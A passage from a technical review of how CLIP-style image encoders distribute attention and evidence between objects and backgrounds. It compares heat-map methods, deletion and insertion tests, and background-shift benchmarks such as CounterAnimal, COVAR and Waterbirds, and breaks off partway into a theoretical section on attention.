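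Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, starts from what the summary token collects in the last attention layer, o = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. They approximate the score as Σ꜀ w꜀o꜀, where w꜀ is now the gradient ∂s/∂o꜀. Patch i then contributes αᵢ Σ꜀ w꜀vᵢ꜀. With the real attention weights, however, the map was nearly as sparse as raw attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced each αᵢ with λᵢ, the query-key product rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

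Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ Σ꜀ w꜀vᵢ꜀).

They also compute the map with a single attention head, because with the usual 12 the map highlighted some of the object's surroundings too. Both changes make the map easier to read but less faithful to the calculation CLIP performs. A patch that received almost no attention can look important, and the surroundings that disappeared may have contributed to the real score.

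### Splitting the image vector into parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, keep the real weights and heads. Since every layer adds its result to the summary token, the image vector is a sum of contributions. Leaving aside normalization, which they handle separately, patch i contributes the following through head h of layer l:

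c(i, l, h) = P α W z.

Here z is the patch token entering the layer, W combines the head's value and output maps, α is the summary token's attention weight on the patch, and P is the encoder's final linear map. Summing these vectors over all layers and heads gives one vector per patch. Its dot product with a text vector is the patch's value on the heat map.

To find out which parts of the encoder matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some contributions with their averages over ImageNet. Doing this for all the feed-forward networks in OpenCLIP's Large model lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing it for every attention layer except the last four also had little effect on accuracy. But these tests cover only direct contributions to the summary token. If a middle layer moves information from the dog's region of an image to the lawn's, the method does not count that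 step, even if a later layer depends on it.

The researchers also described each head in the last four layers by finding which of 3,498 sentences best matched the variation in its output. Some heads specialized in color, shape, counting or location. The researchers tested these descriptions on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds that can mislead a classifier. Replacing the output of each location head with its average raised the Large model's accuracy on its worst group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads raised it to at most 57.7% in five trials. The method therefore found heads that affect the prediction, though the Huge model improved by only six points.

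### Matching words to regions

The other maps credit each patch with part of the total score, so they don't show which word a patch matched. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, split the score into contributions from pairs of patches and words. For patch i and word j, the contribution is

Aᵢⱼ = Σₖ Gᵢₖ Tⱼₖ,

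where Gᵢₖ estimates how much the patch changes the k-th number of the image vector and Tⱼₖ how much the word changes the k-th number of the text vector. To calculate Gᵢₖ, the method moves in 50 steps from the features of a black image to those of the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the total change in the patch's features. The text side starts from a sequence of padding tokens.

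For example, if a patch raises one number by 2 and a word raises the same number by 3, together they contribute 2 × 3 = 6. A patch that lowers the number by 1 contributes −3 with the same word. In COCO photographs with two different objects, Moeller and colleagues found that contributions between a word and its own object were positive in 97.1% of cases, while contributions between the word and the other object were negative in 65.6%.

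Fine-tuning can test the method, because a map that explains an encoder should change when the encoder changes. In an OpenCLIP model, the share of positive contributions that fell inside the object's box ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards. Fine-tuning the model on COCO increased how often the map's highest value fell inside the box, from 63.3% to 83.2% of cases.

About half of the maps that fit the boxes worst came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Some of these maps may still be accurate. When contributions for an object spread onto a tennis court, the map fits the box poorly, but CLIP may have used the court.

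### Blocking clusters of patches

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) is the masking test from *Concept Regions Matter* that leaves the pixels unchanged. It first sorts the patch tokens into seven clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each token in the cluster with the nearest average. The clusters tend to match visible things, such as a dog or a stretch of grass.

For each cluster, the method sets the attention scores toward its patches to minus infinity. Softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero and distributes the attention over the remaining tokens. If s is the original cosine between image and text and sₖ the cosine with cluster k blocked, the cluster's importance is

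wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ).

Every patch in the cluster gets this value on the heat map. Suppose the original cosine is 0.30 and there are three clusters. Blocking the dog lowers the cosine to 0.22, blocking the grass lowers it to 0.28, and blocking the sky leaves it unchanged. The drops are 0.08, 0.02 and 0, so the dog gets 0.8, the grass 0.2 and the sky 0.

Results were stable with three to ten clusters. *Concept Regions Matter* is unclear about which layers the blocking applies to. Its main text applies it in every layer, with a formula that stops all tokens from attending to the cluster, although the stated purpose is to block the summary token. Its supplement describes blocking only in the final layer. These procedures can give opposite results, as a later example shows.

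### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers check heat maps by changing the image in the order that a map suggests. In the deletion test, they replace the highest-scoring 0.5% of pixels with random noise, classify the image, and repeat this for 100 steps, until noise covers half the image. The result, known as the deletion area, is the average accuracy:

Deletion = (1/100) Σₙ accuracy after step n.

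A good map should rank the most important pixels highest, so removing pixels in that order makes accuracy fall quickly and gives a low value. The insertion test starts with a blank image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher values are better.

Zhao and colleagues tested most of the maps below on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with OpenAI's Base model. *Concept Regions Matter* reports the same figures and adds CCI. The value map, from the MaskCLIP method, compares each patch's last-layer value with the text. The last column comes from a separate set of 12,419 ImageNet images with object outlines.

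| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Highest value inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 13.8% |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18.5% |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 57.6% |
| Value map | 0.285 | 0.334 | 40.4% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89.0% |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | not given |

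Raw attention did badly on all three measures. The patch with the most attention lay outside the object in 88% of images, and deleting the patches with the most attention hurt accuracy much less than deleting those ranked highest by Grad-ECLIP or CCI. Attention weights alone are therefore weak evidence of what CLIP uses. This weakens the support for the size view from the attention totals that Abbasi and colleagues cite, but it doesn't affect their retrieval results, because those depend on the output vector.

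CLIP Surgery, the repair by Li and colleagues, matched Grad-ECLIP on insertion but not on deletion. Its maps can outline an object well, but Zhao and colleagues explain that they give nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions often miss the most important pixels.

This comparison has no random-order baseline. Moeller and colleagues included one when they tested OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. They removed or added whole patches and measured the similarity score instead of accuracy, so their areas are on a different scale.

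| Map | Highest value inside the object's box | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, final patch tokens | 21.4% | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| Text similarity, tokens one layer earlier | 38.1% | 20.91 | 20.60 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 21.04 | 20.47 |
| Word-patch contributions | 79.0% | 16.33 | 24.43 |
| Random order | not given | 20.47 | 20.47 |

The similarity map of the final patch tokens did worse than random on both tests. Removing the patches most similar to the caption lowered the score less than removing patches at random, so the reversed maps that Li and colleagues found are misleading about what CLIP uses. Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method, often highlighted the object but ranked the patches no better than chance, so a map that highlights the object doesn't necessarily explain the score.

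### What the tests can and cannot validate

If deleting the regions that a map highlights lowers accuracy much faster than deleting other regions, the map contains some information about which pixels affect the prediction. It is harder to tell how much, because replacing half an image with noise makes it unlike anything in CLIP's training data. Accuracy may therefore fall because of the added noise rather than the missing evidence. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge this criticism of deletion tests.

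The shape of the deleted region may also matter. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each step replaces about 250 pixels, almost exactly the number in one patch. Depending on the map, these pixels might cover a whole patch and destroy it, or be scattered over fifty patches and leave each mostly readable. CCI gives a whole cluster the same value, so its deletions tend to be connected regions. Researchers could test whether this explains some of CCI's lead by deleting regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image. CCI also has an advantage because it chooses regions by removing information, much as the test does.

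Neither test handles duplicate evidence well. If a dog's head and its body are each enough to recognize it, deleting either one changes little, even though CLIP uses both. An insertion test can also reveal an object's outline before most of its texture, and the outline may be enough for the right label.

Changing the caption instead of the image avoids unnatural images. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible alternative that was absent from the image. In a hand-checked sample of 100 COCO pairs, the similarity score fell in 95.2% of cases, as did the contribution to that score from the changed word paired with the original object's box. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases but the contribution in only 74.1%. The method usually identified the mismatch, but less reliably on the generated captions.

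People's opinions of a map are much weaker evidence. When 41 people were asked which map best highlighted the features that distinguish a class, they chose CCI's in 91.2% of comparisons. They were judging what should matter, which may not be what CLIP used. Zhao and colleagues asked 34 people to predict which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without Grad-ECLIP's maps to 80.0% with them. This tests understanding of the model more directly, but everyone saw the maps in the second half, so practice may have helped. The reported p-value of 0.032 also appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

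### Where evidence comes from and where the network stores it

Deleting pixels tests which part of the image the prediction depends on. A map of tokens in a late layer shows which positions hold the information after the tokens have exchanged it, and these can be completely different from the part of the image the prediction depends on.

In a simplified example, an image has one dog patch and three lawn patches, and the three numbers in each token stand for "dog," fur and grass. The dog token is (4, 3, 0), and each lawn token starts as (0, 0, 1). In a middle layer, the lawn tokens copy the dog signal and become (4, 0, 1). In the last layer, the summary token gives nearly all its attention to the lawn tokens, so it also becomes (4, 0, 1). If the text vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0), its cosine similarity with the summary token is 0.97.

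Covering a patch sets its starting numbers to zero but leaves its token in place. The table gives five measurements on this small network, and the last three rows show how far the cosine with "dog" falls.

| Measurement | Dog patch | Lawn patches |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the summary token | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Share of the last layer's attention | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Drop after covering the pixels | 0.97 | −0.03 |
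| Drop after blocking the tokens in the last layer only | 0 | 0.17 |
| Drop after blocking the tokens for all others in every layer | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The lawn is most similar to the summary and gets the attention, but the match depends entirely on the dog's pixels. Covering the lawn slightly improves the match, because the lawn tokens can still copy the dog signal but no longer add grass information. CCI would assign all the importance to the lawn if it blocked clusters only in the last layer, but 85% to the dog if it stopped every token from reading the cluster in every layer.

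This explains how, in the results of Shi and colleagues, the patches most similar to the summary token can be the ones whose pixels matter least. Their masking test covers pixels but leaves the tokens available for storage, so it gives evidence about where the information comes from. It cannot show whether the network depends on the information stored in background tokens.

The same distinction explains why Jiang and colleagues could move high-norm tokens out of the image with little effect on accuracy. If these tokens serve as working space, their position does not necessarily show where their content came from. A linear classifier can read the image's class from a high-norm token, but this does not show whether CLIP uses that information.

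### Results that still conflict

According to the lazy-aggregation account, the encoder collects its summary of the image from background tokens. If CLIP did this in its last layers, maps of direct contributions to the image vector should highlight the background. But when Gandelsman and colleagues used a threshold to split their map into object and background, 75.2% of pixels were labeled correctly, compared with 65.7% for raw attention. Grad-ECLIP's map and the word-patch contributions also use late-layer tokens, and both are usually highest on the object. These maps show which tokens hold the information, not which parts of the image it came from, so that distinction can't explain why they disagree with lazy aggregation.

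Some choices in these methods may favor the object. Grad-ECLIP replaces the real attention weights. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map for all ImageNet classes, which removes any contribution that raises every class equally. But a background token's contribution specifically to "dog" would remain, so the subtraction alone is unlikely to hide a summary of the object.

The evidence therefore favors a weaker version of the background view for CLIP. Background tokens contain information about the whole image and receive much of the attention, but in the last layers the encoder seems to get the class mostly from tokens at the object's position. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that high-norm tokens have small value vectors late in the network. Background tokens may still matter in earlier layers, since maps of direct contributions don't show information passed between patches.

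Swapping tokens would test this more directly. Researchers could copy the background tokens of a dog photograph into the same positions of a cat photograph partway through the network. If the label changed to "dog," the later layers must be getting the class from the background tokens. Repeating the swap at different depths would show where in the network the encoder depends on them.

CCI and text-based decomposition also give different results on Waterbirds. On misclassified images, CCI placed an average of 0.164 of its map on the background, while the decomposition placed only 0.042 there. *Concept Regions Matter* interprets this as evidence that CCI is better at detecting reliance on the background. The improvement from removing location heads suggests that backgrounds cause many of these errors, so the decomposition may understate their influence. For example, by the last four layers,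 tokens on the bird may have absorbed information about the water, which the decomposition would attribute to the bird.

That explanation works if CCI blocks the background in every layer. If it blocks the background only in the final layer, as the supplement states, both methods measure late storage and the fourfold difference needs another explanation. The choice of method matters because *Concept Regions Matter* uses CCI to count errors that come from the background, and the decomposition might give a much lower count.

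## Whether recognition depends on the object or its surroundings

An encoder could recognize a polar bear by its shape and fur, by the snow around it, or by both. Heat maps give conflicting results about how much the surroundings matter, so researchers have also compared accuracy on images with different backgrounds. These comparisons are hard to control because a photograph of a bear on grass usually differs from one of a bear on snow in pose, distance and light as well.

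### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal benchmark from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They collected 300–800 photographs of each animal, discarded those in which the animal was small, unclear or mostly hidden, and labeled the backgrounds by hand as snow, grass, water and so on. An OpenCLIP model classified the photographs among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the hard group. The researchers kept 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5% between the groups, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For example, the model recognized 97.6%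 of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

The benchmark's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the hard group "counter," and later papers often call the easy group "common," although the groups were assigned by accuracy rather than frequency. Wang and colleagues later counted backgrounds using a search tool for training images. They found that the easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list, the hard one was more frequent for seven, including the Arctic fox, and the two were tied for the mink.

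| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, Base, 32-pixel patches (chose the groups) | Captions | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP, Base, 32-pixel patches | Captions | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP, Base, 16-pixel patches | Captions | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP, Large | Captions | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp, Large | Filtered captions | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
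| Vision transformer, Base, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Large | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP models share a reliance on backgrounds and that models trained on ImageNet labels are more robust to these particular changes. Larger encoders and carefully filtered training data gave smaller drops, but adding data did not reliably help. *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

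Some of the drop comes from how the groups were chosen. Suppose an animal has three backgrounds with 150 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. By chance alone, measured accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds would differ by about 7 points on average. This inflates the drop mainly for the model used to choose the groups, which has the largest drop in the table. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the text vectors of 80 different prompts reduced that model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they acknowledge that the selection overfitted the original prompt.

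Chance can't explain why the other models also did worse, but photographs that are hard for one encoder are often hard for others, whatever the reason. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with strong and weak misleading cues. The classes with the largest gaps between the two kinds of image tended to be the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests that the gaps have a common source in the images, which could be the backgrounds or something else that makes the images difficult.

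The selection also puts CLIP at a disadvantage against label-trained models, because the backgrounds chosen were those on which a CLIP model did worst. The strongest models are closer in accuracy. The Large model trained on DataComp and the Large ConvNeXt are nearly equal on the easy group and differ by 1.6 points on the hard one.

### A proof that contrastive training can favor backgrounds

Wang and colleagues also proved that contrastive training doesn't prevent a reliance on backgrounds. In their model, an image has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. The animal feature has an average equal to the label and a standard deviation of σ. The background feature has an average of μ or −μ and a smaller standard deviation, σ_b, and its sign matches the label with probability p. The encoders are linear, and the contrastive loss is simplified. If p is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, the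 error on images whose background contradicts the label is at least 1 − Φ(κ), where

κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²σ_b²].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the bound leaves out terms that vanish as the training set grows. With σ = 1, σ_b = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 1, κ is −0.4, and the encoder gets at least 66% of these contradictory images wrong. When the background agrees with the label, the corresponding bound gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

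The proof assumes that the background is a strong signal and almost always agrees with the label. It therefore shows how a model can come to rely on the background, but not how strongly CLIP does. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images in which each of nine object classes had a typical background color 80% of the time. Contrastive fine-tuning did not clearly improve robustness over ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background color.

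### Removing the background

If backgrounds cause the CounterAnimal drop, removing them should make the easy and hard photographs equally easy to classify. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), using a segmentation model, which divides an image into separate objects. They kept one object, replaced everything else with gray, cropped the image around the object and enlarged the crop to the original size. They usually chose the object for which the encoder gave the true label the highest probability. They also tried choosing the object that an ensemble of CLIP models classified with the most certainty, which doesn't require the true label.

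| Encoder and input | Gap between easy and hard photographs |
|---|---|
| CLIP, whole photograph | 15.0 points |
| CLIP, object on gray, chosen with the true label | 8.5 points |
| CLIP, object on gray, chosen without the label | 8.8 points |
| Alpha-CLIP, whole photograph | 17.0 points |
| Alpha-CLIP, object marked, chosen with the true label | 15.2 points |

More than half of CLIP's gap remained without the background. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that backgrounds contribute to the gap but may not be its main cause, because the hard photographs also seem harder for other reasons. The choice of object made little difference to the gap. The Alpha-CLIP result is weaker evidence because that encoder still receives the whole photograph.

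The 6.5 points that disappeared are only a rough estimate of the background's effect. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so if animals are smaller in the hard photographs, enlargement alone could narrow the gap. A mask can also leave traces of the background around the animal's edge, which could have the opposite effect. Cropping and enlarging the same region without graying out its background would separate the effect of enlargement from that of removing the background.

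### Counting errors caused by the background

*Concept Regions Matter* tried to find the cause of each mistake. For every photograph CLIP misclassified, the researchers used CCI, which blocks clusters of patches, to map the evidence for the predicted class. They compared this map with an automatic outline of the foreground and counted the mistake as a background error if the map overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. Otherwise, they asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes looked alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

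CLIP's Base model with 16-pixel patches misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The paper attributes 6.23% (easy) and 7.26% (hard) to the background, and 60.4% to confusion between similar classes. These must be shares of the misclassified photographs, because 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either group. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate.

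*From What to How* (2025) also suggests that misleading visual cues are not CLIP's main weakness. CLIP was more robust to them than linear classifiers, but considerably worse with printed text and ambiguous names such as "crane," which can mean a bird or a machine.

However, the CCI count can miss errors that depend on the background. Suppose a jaguar stands in grassland. The animal contributes 0.26 to the score for "jaguar" and 0.25 to the score for "cheetah," while the grass contributes nothing to "jaguar" and 0.02 to "cheetah." CLIP then chooses "cheetah" by 0.27 to 0.26. The method would count this as confusion between similar classes because the animal accounts for 93% of the "cheetah" score, but removing the grass would correct the label. A map of the difference between the two scores would show the grass's effect.

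The count also leaves out errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. If snow makes a polar bear easier to recognize, an encoder may misclassify a bear on grass because there is no snow, but the map for the wrong class could still highlight the bear. An error count also excludes correct answers that depend on the background, such as the water ouzel in *Concept Regions Matter* that CLIP recognized from the surrounding water. Such cases could explain some of the difference between the CCI count and the result of Rubinstein and colleagues.

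### Replacing the background

The same paper introduced COVAR, a benchmark that varies the background. The researchers took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. The same CLIP model's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average on the resulting 33,000 images than on the originals.

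The drop varied widely between classes. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Other CLIP models mostly had trouble with the same classes.

The large drop on COVAR is compatible with the low count of background errors on CounterAnimal because the two measure different things. CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds are still plausible places for the animals, which appear fairly large in the photographs, while COVAR includes settings as unlikely as a shark in a living room. Replacing the background also removes helpful cues and can change the prediction when two classes score almost equally, and the CCI count can miss both effects.

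On COVAR's edited images, CCI attributed 15.6% of CLIP's errors to the background. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of these images, so the errors attributed to the background affected about 7.5% of the images. This is less than a third of the 23.8-point drop, even though only the background was supposed to change. Either CCI's count misses much of the background's effect, or the editing changed the objects too.

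The drop in accuracy probably comes from both the new backgrounds and unintended changes to the subject. The researchers told Emu2 to keep the subject intact, and they state that only background pixels changed, but they don't report measuring this. A generative editor can redraw an animal while changing its surroundings. Losing fine texture would hurt recognition more for a lizard that closely resembles other lizards than for a warplane, so it could also explain some of the variation between classes. Pasting the original object's pixels back into each edited image would show how much the editing itself had reduced accuracy.

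Damage to the objects can't explain the whole pattern, though. Images with a railway track tended to be labeled "bullet train" or "freight car," neither of which is among COVAR's 33 classes. There's no particular reason blurring would make a lizard look like a freight car, so the track must have influenced some of these labels.

### Eighteen encoders on COVAR

*Concept Regions Matter* compared 18 CLIP-type encoders, including SigLIP and SigLIP 2, on the new backgrounds and on further altered versions. The researchers made the object smaller by extending the image outward with generated surroundings, up to eight times the original scale. The table gives background errors as shares of all images, calculated from the reported accuracies and shares of errors.

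| Encoder | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Base, 32-pixel patches | 47.9% | 7% | 22.1% | 30% |
| OpenAI, Base, 16-pixel patches | 52.2% | 7% | 25.0% | 25% |
| DataComp, Base, 32-pixel patches | 55.8% | 10% | 24.2% | 38% |
| DataComp, Base, 16-pixel patches | 55.7% | 6% | 27.2% | 22% |
| LAION, bigG (the largest) | 61.6% | 7% | 33.5% | 22% |
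| DFN, Huge, 378-pixel images | 65.2% | 6% | 39.3% | 18% |
| SigLIP 2, Base, 32-pixel patches | 54.8% | 16% | 25.6% | 34% |
| SigLIP 2, Base, 16-pixel patches, 384-pixel images | 64.1% | 7% | 37.8% | 23% |

Shrinking the object sharply lowered accuracy for every encoder. Even the most accurate, the Huge model trained on DFN data, lost 26 points, and its background errors tripled. This fits the view that an object's size affects how much it contributes to the image vector, though a smaller object also loses detail. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy even more for 12 of the 18 encoders, but the share of errors that CCI attributed to the background rose much less.

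The researchers recommend smaller patches to reduce reliance on the background. Results from the DataComp and SigLIP 2 models support this, but the SigLIP 2 models in the table also differ in image size. With OpenAI's models, smaller patches helped only when the object was small. On the ordinary new backgrounds, the share of errors attributed to the background was slightly higher with 16-pixel patches (15.6%) than with 32-pixel patches (14.0%).

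### Pasting the same object onto another background

Pasting a cut-out object onto a new background avoids redrawing the object, so its pixels stay the same. Waterbirds is the best-known dataset made this way. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. These differences of 18.2 and 8.6 points are good evidence that the background affects classification, at least when the choice is between two kinds of bird and each background is typical of one of them.

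ImageNet-9 similarly varies the backgrounds of objects from nine broad classes. In its Mixed-Same images, the background comes from another photograph of the same class, while in Mixed-Rand it comes from a photograph of a random class. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-9 in *LeVLJEPA* to test whether contrastive training increases reliance on backgrounds. They trained three encoders with the same Base design on the same roughly 92 million image-caption pairs. One used CLIP's loss and another used SigLIP's. The third predicted each caption vector from its image vector and vice versa, without comparing mismatched pairs, and used an extra loss term to keep the vectors spread out.

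The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's summary token, using the original images, and tested it on the mixed ones.

| Training loss | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Drop, original to Mixed-Rand | Drop, Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 18.1 points | 11.1 points |
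| Not contrastive | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 17.2 points | 11.3 points |

Kuhn and colleagues interpret the third encoder's smaller drop from the original images as a sign that it focuses more on objects. But that drop includes the effect of cutting and pasting, which lowers accuracy even when the new background suits the object. The drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand better isolates the effect of a misleading background, and it is slightly smaller for SigLIP than for the non-contrastive encoder. Contrasting mismatched pairs therefore seems to have little effect on background reliance, at least in this experiment.

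These figures don't directly measure zero-shot recognition. The linear classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, where backgrounds help predict the class, so it could have learned to use background information that a text vector would ignore.

Removing the background can greatly improve accuracy on these datasets, but part of the reported gain depends on using the true label to choose which object to keep. When Rubinstein and colleagues chose the object this way, CLIP's accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose from 91.9% to 95.2%, but when they chose it without the label, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. On the group of Waterbirds images where CLIP was least accurate, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% with the label but only to 86.8% without it.

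### Separating the object from the background in the image vector

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, propose that an image vector is close to the sum of an object part and a background part. They pasted COCO objects onto photographs of places to make 300,000 scenes. If v_a is the vector for the object alone, v_b the vector for the background alone and v_ab the vector for the scene, all with length 1, their additivity score is

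S = v_ab · (v_a + v_b) / ‖v_a + v_b‖.

Among Base-size vision transformers, SigLIP 2 had an average score of 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, compared with 0.72–0.75 for label-trained models and 0.66 for DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas suggest that this strong background component may explain many errors.

However, a high score doesn't prove that the vector contains a background part. Image vectors from these encoders point in similar directions, so even two unrelated images can have a high cosine, c. An encoder that ignored the background would give the scene the same vector as the object, and S would be √((1 + c)/2). If c were 0.66, that encoder would score 0.91, the same as SigLIP 2. Comparing the scene with the object alone, as well as with the sum, would help show whether the vector contains a background part.

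In their next, more informative experiment, the researchers pasted one object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting vectors. As they used more backgrounds, the average became more similar to the text for the object and less similar to the text for any background. We would expect this if the object's contribution to the vector stays fairly constant while the backgrounds' contributions average out.

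They used these averages, called anchors, in a training method named Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP). For each object, a frozen copy of the encoder supplies the anchor a. A second copy then learns to give the object the same vector on any background, by minimizing

1 − cos(f(x), a),

where f(x) is the vector for the object on a new random background.

In zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, BAP raised CLIP's average accuracy from 74.5% to 87.3% and its worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 72.1%. For SigLIP 2, average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.7%, but worst-group accuracy rose only from 50.9% to 59.1%. The training objects were also birds, so some of the improvement may come from additional training on birds.

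In a harder test that controls for this, the researchers trained linear classifiers on images in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst group was 24.5% with the original CLIP encoder, 91.8% after BAP, and 71.4% after ordinary training with labels on the same pasted images. BAP also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, so the benefit carried over to natural photographs.

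BAP's success is only indirect evidence for the sum, because training an encoder to ignore backgrounds doesn't require additivity. When the researchers replaced the anchors with one random vector for each class, the encoder's worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on pasted birds but only 11.7% on real photographs. The anchors seem to matter mainly because they preserve what the encoder had already learned about objects.

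Zaazou and Thomas also measured how far the average vector for a set of birds moved when the background changed, relative to the variation among the birds. With BAP, this background sensitivity index fell from 30.4 to 2.2 for CLIP and from 36.8 to 2.5 for SigLIP 2. The original encoders therefore retain background information, and training can remove much of it. But BAP also made the encoders worse at recognizing scenes. For a caption such as "Foggy morning in the harbor," much of the information removed would be content that the caption describes.

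### Errors and shifts away from the foreground

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words around a class name, such as "A photo of a," with learned vectors. In *FVG-PT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined images that CLIP and CoOp, a prompt-tuned version of it, classified differently. In Grad-CAM maps of the misclassified images, the highlighted area had often shifted from the main object to irrelevant background. Among the models they compared, more accurate ones tended to have smaller shifts. They attribute many of the errors to misplaced attention.

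This evidence is correlational, and the wrong label could be the reason the map highlights the background. If the model wrongly chooses "lawn mower" for a dog on a lawn, a map for "lawn mower" will probably highlight the grass, whatever caused the mistake. Grad-CAM was also among the weaker mapping methods in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

CoOp raises another problem for this explanation, because it changes only the text prompt and leaves the image encoder's attention weights and the image vector the same. Any difference between the maps before and after tuning must come from how the new text vectors match the image vector. The tuned prompt may give more weight to background information already in that vector, but it can't have changed which regions the encoder attends to.

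Li and colleagues designed FVG-PT to correct the shift. It cuts out the foreground and trains small networks to make predictions from the whole image resemble predictions from the foreground alone. Another small network estimates how reliable each cut-out is, because some are incomplete or lead to worse predictions. The correction is applied to the image and text vectors after the encoders produce them, so better accuracy would show that reweighting the vectors' contents helps, but not that the encoder's attention had moved. For classes absent from the tuning data, FVG-PT skips this correction and combines the tuned model's scores with those of the original CLIP, because too much emphasis on the foreground can make unfamiliar classes harder to recognize.

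## Whether captions or architecture set the focus

An encoder might favor part of an image because captions mention it, because attention lets information collect there, or because it covers many patches. Comparing published encoders rarely separates these causes, since the encoders tend to differ in their captions, images and networks. A better test changes only the captions, only the images or only the network.

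| Account | New captions, same architecture | New architecture, same captions |
|---|---|---|
| Captions set the focus | The image vector keeps different things, and masking tests pick out different regions | The vector keeps mostly the same things |
| Lazy aggregation | Background patches stay similar to the summary token | Shorter-range attention or different pooling moves the similarity toward the object |
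| Size and position set the focus | Large, central objects keep their advantage | Pooling that depends less on the number of patches reduces the advantage |

Shi and colleagues attribute lazy aggregation both to architecture and to the lack of labels for single patches. On their account, better captions would not help as long as training still matches each caption with the whole image.

### A theorem about attention and area

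Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, worked out how attention develops when gradient descent trains a very small vision transformer. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss.

Their images have P patches and come in several types. Each type divides the patches into areas in its own way, and all patches in an area show the same feature, at a strength that varies from image to image. The features are vectors at right angles to one another. The largest area has on the order of P raised to a power above 0.5 patches, while each of the others has at most the order of P^0.5. The difference can be modest. Ignoring constant factors, an image with 10,000 patches could have 251 in the largest area and 100 in each of the others.

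The network has one attention layer with one head. The score that patch p gives to patch q is

eₚᵀ Q x_q,

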